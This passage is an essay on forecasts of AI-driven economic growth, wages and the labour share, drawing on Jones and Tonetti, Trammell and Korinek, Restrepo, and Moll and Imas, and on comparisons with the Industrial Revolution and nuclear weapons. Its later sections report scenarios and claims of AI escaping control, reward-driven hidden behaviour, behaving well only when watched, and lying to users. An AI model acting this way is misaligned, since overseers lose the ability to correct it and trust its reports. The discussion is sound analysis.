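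In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The numbers have changed as the work has progressed, and the May figures in the table come from slides Jones presented on 1 May 2026.

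| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past pattern: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: annual growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: annual growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Jones and Tonetti released another version in November 2026, so the May figures are not from their latest version. The slow simulation changed little across the earlier versions. In it, growth takes decades to rise from 2 percent a year to 3 percent, and people would hardly notice the difference for most of a working life.

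The fast simulation is much more dramatic. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the result only shows that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The simulation also starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent a year, roughly twice the actual American rate, so it is safer to read 2040 as 20 years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers, whenever that happens.

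The very long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers. In the slow simulation, the two outcomes look almost the same for the first 75 years, so economic data from the next few decades may do little to show which one is coming.

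In an intermediate case, the share of work left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. The outcome then depends on the strength of the feedback between automation and research, which Jones and Tonetti measure by a number Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at

Φ × n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. In the March version, Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. With population growing at 1 percent a year, 0.95 implies that even the slow simulation eventually reaches growth of 19 percent a year. But nobody can estimate Φ precisely enough to rely on this, since a Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent and a Φ of 0.98 would give 49 percent. The slow acceleration over the first few decades is a sturdier result than the eventual growth rate.

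Jones presents the case to a wider audience in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He describes one scenario in which AI greatly accelerates growth and another in which it only helps keep growth at 2 percent, and he expects something in between. Growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he writes in the essay's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026). According to an author's note, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, though the company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

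The same reasoning makes Jones more worried about AI's dangers. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before it gets much richer, but an attacker can do harm by breaking just one. Someone could use an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI raises growth much.

### Objections and possible replies

The model has a fixed list of tasks, but firms keep redesigning their work to avoid tasks that hold them up. A builder who can't automate bricklaying on site may be able to order finished walls from a factory. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about the January version, adds that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. In reality, inventors would have a strong financial reason to work on whichever task was the bottleneck.

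Jones and Tonetti can accept much of this. They treat a new method as an improvement in an old task, such as tilling soil, which farmers have done by hand, with an ox and plough, and with satellite-guided tractors. Factory-made walls are likewise an improvement in an old task. They also tried a version in which inventors create new products that need new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions. Inventors have always had a reason to get around expensive bottlenecks, so past rates of automation already include their efforts. Redesign therefore makes the forecast too low only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to get around than before.

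That is possible, and it leads to the more serious objection that past automation is a poor guide to AI. A loom could only weave, so inventors had to automate the economy roughly one task at a time. An AI model that learns to write software can also draft contracts and analyse data. If such general ability keeps growing, AI could automate many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they cover almost none of this kind of automation.

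*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* similarly argues that the model's parameters may not hold, because AI may help scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, which would change the historical relationship between research spending and new ideas. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent recursive self-improvement as a separate process. The post suggests adding "digital labour", a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment in AI. In the model, the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on economic growth, and digital workers could remove it.

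The fast simulation partly answers the objection, because it already assumes a sharp break with the past. But its rate of automation comes from the computer industry, where machines took over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the model doesn't rule out a faster rate. The reply to the objection about digital labour is stronger. In the model, an AI agent that does a clerk's work is already a very productive machine, and calling it a worker doesn't increase the range of tasks it can do. Unlimited digital workers would make cognitive work free, but with σ at 0.5 that would at most double output, even after the clerks had found other jobs. For output to rise further, machines would have to do physical work too, or digital scientists would have to invent machines that could.

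A simple calculation shows how far automation would have to speed up. As long as the labour share is steady and people hardly improve at individual tasks, output per hour grows by about

x/(1 − σ),

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, growth of 20 percent a year requires an x of about 14 percent, or eight times the average in private business since 1950. Moll and Imas, who are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for growth in the next 10 to 15 years. That needs an x of only about 3 percent, a little under twice the historical average. Economists could track x from now on, preferably with something better than a chatbot's estimates, and they would learn more from it than from another argument about whether AI resembles earlier technologies.

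Finally, full automation may come early. Some technologists expect robots that match a typical worker at almost any physical job by about 2030. If they are right, people would no longer do any of the slow tasks, so σ, which measures how far slow tasks hold back fast ones, would stop mattering. Growth would then depend on how quickly robots could build more robots, and on supplies of energy and materials. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines can do everything, but they expect that to happen later than the technologists do. They think people will probably go on rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and helping elderly patients with dementia through confused nights for at least several decades. Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for them.

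Critics can point out that physical production could expand enormously without automated kindergartens, as long as robots could build power stations, chip factories and more robots. But GDP counts everything people buy, in proportion to what they spend on it. If parents still wanted human teachers, those teachers' wages would take up a growing share of spending as manufactured goods became almost free. Factories could then double their output every year or two while GDP grew much more slowly.

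## AI as a replacement for human labour, and the Industrial Revolution comparison

People who expect explosive growth usually think that AI will learn to do the slow tasks as well as the fast ones, leaving no weak link. They compare AI to a new workforce, and look for precedents in the two times when world economic growth sped up for good, after the invention of farming and with the Industrial Revolution. They forecast much faster growth than electricity or computing brought. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

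### A workforce that can be copied

Each worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate, but a company has to train an AI model only once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) expects that the computers used for training could then run millions of copies of the model, which could work separately or together, as a firm's staff does. The copies could also order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory robots. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in one country, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

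The number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, since revised) estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, 10 million would become 160 million, roughly the size of the American workforce, in 40 months. But the estimate assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites figures of up to 10^18, in which case the same chips could run only 10,000 researchers. That thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so it would delay the AI workforce by only about eight years if the stock of chips kept growing as fast.

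Amodei doesn't expect such a workforce to transform the world in days, because he thinks other factors will limit what intelligence can do, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, physicists can't choose between theories without data from bigger accelerators, and the law requires clinical trials. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, and suggests that sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible.

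### Earlier changes in the pace of growth

The growth rates for past centuries in this table come from the magazine article *Eureka all day long* (2025). The last row shows what explosive growth would mean.

| Period | Annual growth of world output | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–1700 | about 0.1% | 700 to 1,000 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 140 years |
| End of the 19th century | 1.9% | 37 years |
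| 20th century | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Explosive growth | 20–30% | 2.6 to 3.8 years |

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 220,000 years before farming and about every 900 years once people farmed.

The early figures are uncertain. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so historians infer it from guesses about population and assumptions about how close most people lived to subsistence. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the annual rate, compounded over 17 centuries, changes the total growth by a factor of 2.3. Hanson's figure for hunter-gatherers could easily be wrong by much more.

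The acceleration itself is much more certain, for a reason the economist Lant Pritchett gave in 1997. If income per person had grown by 2 percent a year in the two centuries before 1870, people in 1670 would have had a fiftieth of what people had in 1870, and they would have starved.

Historians and economists are less sure whether growth jumped twice or sped up more or less continuously. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Michael Kremer and David Roodman that favours continuous acceleration, at least in population. In Kremer's model, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

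This is the best historical argument for the replacement view. If AI can do people's work, an economy can once again turn extra output into extra workers, in the time it takes to build a data centre or a robot factory. Steady growth would then be an exception in a long history of accelerating growth. But the old loop ran too slowly to be a guide to the speed of the new one, which depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

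### Growth when machines do all the work

The Solow model, a standard textbook account of growth, makes this precise. An economy saves a share s of its output Y and invests it in capital K, while a share d of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate

s × Y/K − d.

Suppose the economy produces a third of a dollar of output a year for each dollar of capital, people save 25 percent of that output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3 percent a year.

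Saving alone can't sustain growth while production needs workers, because adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If the number of machines doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about 26 percent, using the usual exponent of one third on capital. Output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and capital growth drops to about a quarter of a percent. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology makes each hour of work more productive.

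If machines do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Output per unit of capital (Y/K) therefore stays at some constant A, so the economy grows at the rate s × A − d for as long as people keep saving, where s is the share of output saved and d is the depreciation rate. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Annual growth | Time to double |
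|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 0.6 | 10% | 7 years |
| 1 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| 1.4 | 30% | 2.6 years |

In the first row, machines do everything but produce no more per dollar of capital than today's economy does, and growth stays close to its present rate. Explosive growth also requires machines that quickly earn back their cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and produces $33,000 worth of goods a year has an A of one third. If it cost $33,000, its A would be 1. Growth accelerates if engineers keep making such machines cheaper. If A starts at 1 and rises by 5 percent a year, growth reaches 36 percent after ten years.

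People this rich might save less. With A at 1, saving would have to fall from 25 to 15 percent of output to reduce growth to 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising returns would keep people investing unless they became steadily less willing to postpone spending as they got richer. They also cite evidence that owners of capital save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, so a shift of income towards owners could raise saving.

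Land, energy and minerals could slow growth too. If these earn a fixed share of income and machines do everything else, Trammell and Korinek's formula for long-run growth is

growth of technology ÷ share of income going to natural resources.

Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. If their share were 5 percent, technology that improves by 1 percent a year would produce annual growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where labour and resources together earn two thirds of income. The result is very sensitive to that share. If resources earned 20 percent of income, growth would be only 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek accept that scarce resources could eventually take a much larger share of income and slow growth. They expect a long period of acceleration first, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that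 reaches the ground.

This kind of growth could begin without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a robot costs $150,000 a year and a person doing the same job earns $60,000. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes cheaper after about 46 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of fast growth and a falling labour share will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will come in the 2030s.

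### Computing power, wages and the labour share

Restrepo reaches a calmer picture of growth by treating computing power as the scarce resource. He assumes that with enough of it AI can do any job, including physical work through machines. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live performance is probably supplementary. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

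Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to do everything that workers do, and A is now output per unit of computing power.

Output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, 15 percent annual growth in computing power produces 20 percent economic growth. Growth is fast but doesn't accelerate without limit, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given.

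Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider that a serious gap. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Progress in graphics chips held up for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If efficiency stalls, ten times the computing power would cost ten times as much, and it would still be cheaper to have people do many of the tasks that AI could do.

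In Restrepo's model, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace him. If the economy has as much computing power as it would take to replace all workers, workers receive half of all income. If it has nine times that amount, they receive 10 percent, and if it has 99 times, they receive 1 percent, but their wages in dollars are the same in all three cases. Labour's share of income approaches zero because other income keeps growing.

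Restrepo also argues that workers as a group will earn at least as much as before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages there, so competitive employers outside the zone must pay at least that much in total. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Workers could also still suffer losses along the way, since Restrepo compares their wages with those in an economy that has no AI or computing power at all. Thompson and colleagues point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

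Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can collapse before automation is complete. They stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then fall once there are too few remaining human tasks to keep it scarce. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in wages a robust result but the later fall much less so. Their own review shows how much depends on the assumptions:

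| If machines do production work | Long-run growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| As good but imperfect substitutes for people | Keeps accelerating | Rise rapidly |
| As perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
| As imperfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Higher than before | May rise or fall |
| As perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Higher than before | Fall towards zero |

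The labour share falls to zero in every row. Trammell and Korinek explain the first two rows by comparing robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once employers have invested enough to equip them, while immigrants with different skills raise existing workers' total earnings. But very efficient robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools that people work with.

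Two later papers describe ways people could remain essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that workers can keep a positive share of income for a long time if physical tasks take enough computing power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people check AI's work, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth. Both reintroduce a weak link, so they challenge the premise that AI will replace labour more than the conclusions drawn from it.

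### Whether the Industrial Revolution is a good comparison

The Industrial Revolution shows that a growth rate which has lasted for centuries can change permanently. It is a less helpful guide to how quickly AI could cause such a change. Annual world growth took more than 200 years to rise from about 0.1 percent to 2.8 percent, and steam contributed almost nothing to British growth before 1830. A rise from 2.8 percent to 20 or 30 percent within a decade or two would be a smaller proportional increase, but it would happen much faster.

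Two past transitions are far too few to establish that transitions shorten in proportion to the economy's doubling time. If they did, the equivalent of a 200-year change that began in an economy that doubled every 900 years would take five or six years today, with a doubling time of 25 years.

Historians also disagree with the replacement view about what caused the break. Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised technological progress in the long run, rather than fast productivity growth at the time. AI may well provide another such method, since it can do research. But the Industrial Revolution never made workers unnecessary. Machines took over spinning and weaving, people found other work, and labour's share of income in industrial countries stayed roughly constant over the long run. The Industrial Revolution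 is therefore much better evidence that AI will speed up invention than that growth will explode because machines no longer need people.

The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century. He named the period of stagnation "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of Manchester's workers. According to Kishtainy, many hand-loom weavers in Manchester were working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages.

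Economists dispute how much of this wage stagnation to blame on technology. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for technology doing major harm to workers' living standards. Britain's population was growing quickly at the time, which tends to hold wages down regardless of technology, and steam power was hardly in use for much of the stagnation. Mechanised weaving clearly ruined the handloom weavers, but that doesn't establish why average wages stagnated.

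Kishtainy attributes the end of Engels' pause to new kinds of work, such as engineering and operating telephones, in which people were better than machines. If AI can do whatever people can, it can do the new jobs too. Amodei worries about this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that earlier technologies affected only a small part of the range of human abilities. The optimistic reading of the pause therefore depends on the replacement view being wrong.

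### Whether workers are like horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1900 and only about 3 million by 1960. Earlier technologies had not displaced horses. Railways, for example, needed horse-drawn carts to bring goods to the station. Engines then became able to do nearly everything a horse could do, and horses had no new work to move into.

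Trammell and Korinek doubt that this settles what will happen to wages. Total spending on horses has fluctuated since cars arrived but has not approached zero, because people still pay to ride them and watch them race. Similarly, people may keep paying for human athletes, priests and nannies. But racing did not help the horses that pulled ploughs, and these jobs would do little for most workers if they employed only a few of them.

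The comparison with horses works best where natural resources are scarce. A horse needs several acres of pasture and hay, and once farmers could earn more from that land with a tractor, horses were no longer worth feeding. Restrepo's floor under wages fails for the same reason if workers have to compete with machines for land or energy. Where these resources are plentiful, people can at least keep producing for one another, which horses could not do. People can also own the machines and vote to tax them. Workers whose wages fell to almost nothing could still be rich if they owned shares or received a public income, so the comparison is a better guide to the risk to wages than to the risk to living standards.

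### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept the Solow argument for explosive growth in theory, but they doubt that it applies to the next 10 to 15 years because they think five conditions would all have to hold. Moll has bet money on this view (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). They add that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

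Firms would have to automate work quickly and in every part of the economy. Moll and Imas expect long and unpredictable delays between what AI can do and what firms do with it. The best reply is that a copied worker can start in a thousand firms on the same day, and that capital would grow explosively even if machines took over only the production of other machines. Trammell and Korinek model a case like this, in which people still use machines to make consumer goods. If capital grows by 20 percent a year and has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows by about 6.7 percent a year. That would be extraordinary, but consumption would not grow at double-digit rates until machines took over more of the work that serves consumers directly.

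People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, since GDP weights each kind of output by spending. If automated output grows by 50 percent a year and everything else by 2 percent, the economy grows by 31 percent when automated goods make up 60 percent of spending, but by only 7 percent when they make up 10 percent. Moll and Imas think spending will shift towards messy jobs, human company and scarce materials, as in the weak-link model. Restrepo replies that people may come to prefer the machine. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would insist on a human one. That seems plausible for medicine, but people paying for live music or childcare may want a human however good the machine gets. Trammell adds that self-replicating robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, so Moll and Imas could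 be right about GDP even if people's lives changed radically.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that a fully automated economy must decline because workers are also its customers. But if wages fall and output doesn't, the income workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or build more machines, and governments can tax the owners and pay everyone else. This is a good answer for the long run. In the short run, millions of people could lose their jobs and cut their spending before owners or governments made up the difference, and firms that expected a slump would postpone the investment that fast growth needs.

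A further condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much of what the economy produces. Amodei expects such attacks to become a serious threat but has some hope that investment in defence can keep up. In the Solow formula, destruction of capital works like extra depreciation, so with A at 1, attacks would have to destroy a further 10 percent of all capital every year to bring growth down from 20 to 10 percent. Nothing close to that has happened in peacetime. Fear of attacks could do more damage than the attacks if it led banks and power companies to refuse to let AI agents run their systems.

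Finally, Moll and Imas think double-digit growth needs explosive technological progress, with AI automating research. I would be most willing to drop this condition.

In the Solow model, growth of 10 percent requires an A of 0.6, and no further progress is needed after that, so a single large fall in the cost of machines would be enough. But machines would have to become nearly twice as productive per dollar as today's capital and take over almost all human work, both within 15 years. AI that speeds up research would make this much more likely. Without it, the case for double-digit growth by 2040 depends on ordinary engineering making robots cheap and capable enough in time.

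## AI as a new kind of actor, or as a social institution

The growth models in the last two sections treat AI as capital that does what its owner wants, so they cover only how much it produces and who gets the income. Some people instead expect advanced AI to pursue goals that its owners did not choose, in which case owning it may not mean controlling it. Others see a large language model as a new way to organise what people already know, like a market or a bureaucracy, rather than as an actor. They expect its main effects to be on who has power over whom.

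### Where an AI's goals could come from

In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machines within thirty years. He wrote that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The best-known recent version of this idea is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. The political scientist Henry Farrell summarises the plot in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. AI companies use AI to speed up their own research until their systems surpass people, and the systems then exploit the rivalry between the United States and China to escape control. In the worst ending, the only humanlike creatures left by 2035 are engineered ones that are to people "what corgis are to wolves", and robots are spreading through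 the solar system.

The plot depends on AI improving itself quickly, which is a separate dispute, and on AI having goals. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander explains how his team expected AI to develop goals. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of human text, which teaches it to imitate people. Customers want agents that can finish long tasks, so developers then train the model on work such as coding and reward it for success. This strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, including unintended behaviour. One OpenAI model secretly used a calculator to add 1 and 1 while answering about 5 percent of unrelated questions, apparently because its training had rewarded using the calculator.

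A chess program that loses its queen looks for another way to win, and that is enough to say it has a goal in this sense, even if it has no consciousness or desires. Alexander worries that an agent trained for success will learn to seek it by means its developers would forbid, and to acquire abilities that help with almost any task. Growth models leave this out, though a policy such as taxing the machines' owners to support people who lose their wages works only if owners and governments can still control the machines.

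### Alexander's answer to the claim that adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider AI a tool, expect institutions to take decades to adopt it. In summer 2025, Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted.

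| Evidence for slow adoption | Alexander's answer |
|---|---|
| Most systems that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, still use decades-old statistics | An institution had to buy and install those systems, but anyone can open a chatbot |
| A hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, so hospitals are right to be careful | In one study, 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions |
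| Safety concerns and regulation slow the most serious uses | The share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, although some lawyers cited cases that AI had invented |
| Americans used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours in August 2024 | A few minutes can matter, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session |
| Factories need robots and refitting | This is a real barrier, but AI can help with the engineering and the paperwork |

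Alexander, a doctor, says he and his colleagues type a treatment plan into a language model and ask what they have missed. He thinks AI spreads easily because it is general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

These figures show that many professionals use AI, but not how much it changes their work. A doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month may count towards the 76 percent. In Narayanan's terms, this is early adoption. The slow stage, when hospitals and law firms reorganise, could still take decades. The tariff example is weaker because, although four popular chatbots suggested a formula like the one behind the American tariffs of April 2025, the government denies that it used AI.

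Alexander's better argument is that his scenario only requires AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI, not most firms. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. In a survey he cites, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before this happens in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so the comparison with the slow electrification of factories doesn't answer this part of the argument.

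The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Alexander responds to the example of self-driving cars, which took two decades, by pointing out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. He concludes that the cars took so long because today's AI learns little from each example, and that this could improve. The comparison understates how much learning a teenager needs, since teenagers have already spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But it does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades of driving.

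### The species comparison

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes humanlike AI as the first humanlike being people would have dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. Vinge's rabbit analogy supports a similar prediction, that the more capable species decides what happens to the less capable one. In the earlier cases, this happened only because people could plan, cooperate and make tools far better than other animals and also wanted land and food that those animals needed.

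People disagree about whether AI can greatly surpass humans in the abilities that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already near the limit of what is possible. Alexander sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters, but researchers later found amateurs who did better, and teams of those amateurs did better still. This is a good reply, though he admits that forecasting may be close to its limit. Contests between AI and expert teams can settle the disagreement.

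Neanderthals had no say in which modern humans had children, whereas AI companies can try to prevent conflicting aims by deciding which models to correct, copy or delete. The breeding of wolves into more obedient dogs may therefore be a better precedent. But breeders can select only for behaviour they can see, and selecting models for good behaviour will also favour any that behave well only when someone is watching. According to Prospect, Kokotajlo has said that AIs already tell users things they seem to know are false, against their instructions. Unlike the modern humans who met Neanderthals, AI also still depends on chips and power stations that people run.

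The species comparison implies that people will not stay in control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. By the time anyone could test that directly, it might be too late to respond, so earlier signs matter more. It would count against the comparison if agents broke rules less often under the same safeguards as they became more capable and took on longer tasks. Defenders of the comparison could always reply that the agents had learned to hide their violations. Unless they had a way to check this, such as tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, their view would fit any result.

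Comparing AI to aliens adds little to this. AI engineers sometimes call language models "shoggoths", after the shapeless servants that rebel against their masters in an H. P. Lovecraft story. They use the name to suggest that nobody knows what lies behind a chatbot's politeness. The warning is fair, but unknown motives could lead to any behaviour, so the comparison can't help us predict what AI will do. Language models also learned from human writing, so they are less foreign than aliens would be.

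### The nuclear comparison

The comparison with nuclear weapons is about danger and applies even if AI has no goals, because people could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Makrehchi compares the two because some failures of either would be irreversible, and because the same knowledge serves peaceful and destructive purposes. A model that helps design medicines might also help design a pathogen.

Growth models describe typical years, and a risk of this kind hardly appears in them. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

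1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent,

although almost every year would look normal. Makrehchi notes that ordinary life continued after 1945 under deterrence and treaties.

That history is less encouraging for AI. Nuclear treaties worked partly because a bomb requires rare material and large plants to make it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the huge number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model, and the AI Futures Project mentions agreements to keep such chips from rogue states as one possible policy. But anyone who obtains a finished model can easily copy it, and AI companies, unlike warhead makers, earn money by spreading their product as widely as they can. If the nuclear comparison holds for control as well as for danger, only a few governments and companies will have the most dangerous systems. The comparison fails for control if people can freely download equally dangerous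 models a year after the first ones appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is "speculative" in a way that nuclear war is not, because the true risk might be zero. AI Futures Project answers that nobody has a solid estimate for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The example of nuclear war shows that governments already prepare for risks they can't measure. But people disagree about whether AI would ever act on goals that conflict with theirs, whereas everyone agrees that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city.

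### Models as summaries of what people know

Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think it is a basic mistake to treat language models as developing agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare the models to writing and print, which pass on what other people know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense that knowledge into a form people can use.

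A price is the simplest example of how social institutions condense information so that people can act on it. When drought ruins a harvest abroad, flour gets more expensive and a baker uses less of it, even if he never hears about the drought. Millions of people can act on the price because it leaves out nearly everything about the drought. Government statistics and official categories work similarly. A language model condenses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns that anyone can use by typing a request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants and on the judgement of workers who rated the model's answers during training.

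The word "summary" fits AI less well than it did when the paper appeared in March 2025. A summary can combine known facts in new ways, as Farrell and his co-authors hoped models would do for science. But developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and AI has produced new mathematical results that no library catalogue could. The argument's remaining claim, about what these models leave out and who gains from it, doesn't depend on whether all their knowledge came from people.

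Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that every statistical model gives up some accuracy in rare cases to do better in common ones. Suppose a benefits office has 900 ordinary claims and 100 unusual ones, and must choose between two AI systems. System A gets 99 percent of the ordinary claims and 40 percent of the unusual ones right, for a total of 931. System B gets 95 percent and 70 percent right, for a total of 925. An office that looks only at overall accuracy will choose A, which makes 60 mistakes on the unusual claims, twice as many as B. Better models can reduce errors in both common and rare cases, but some situations will always be too rare or too new to learn from.

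### Who gains power and who decides

Somebody may be able to exploit whatever a summary leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers across the country could trade without inspecting it. Suppose wheat with a quality score of at least 60 sold as top grade for $1.00 a bushel, and anything lower sold for 80 cents. The owner of a grain warehouse could buy a bushel that scored 70 and another that scored 50 for $1.80, mix them, and sell both as top grade for $2.00. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how, because the rules looked purely technical.

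Farrell and his co-authors expect AI to have a similar effect, moving power towards the organisations that can use it fully and away from the people whose data it draws on or whose cases it handles. Writers and publishers have always fought over how to divide the income from information, and the few companies that own models trained on nearly everyone's writing are in a strong position to take more of it. The paper leaves the effect on culture open. Models that reproduce what is most common may make writing and ideas more alike, but developers could also build groups of models with different perspectives that argue with one another. In the past, people had to build institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance to limit the harm from print and markets.

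Growth models leave out most of this because they take institutions as given. GDP is a summary of the kind Farrell describes, and it can rise while a benefits office makes worse decisions about unusual claims.

The question of who decides matters most inside governments. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in 2025 that orders now lose some of their meaning at each level of an organisation, but that millions of AI agents would soon carry them out at once. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials not only pass on orders but also weigh aims that nobody has ranked, as American officials did in the Second World War when they divided supplies between the army and civilians. An AI can propose a balance between such aims, but no test can show that the balance is right. Subordinates can also manipulate what the AI reads. Chinese provincial officials already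 distort the economic statistics on which their superiors judge them, and they could also distort the documents an AI uses to write a report.

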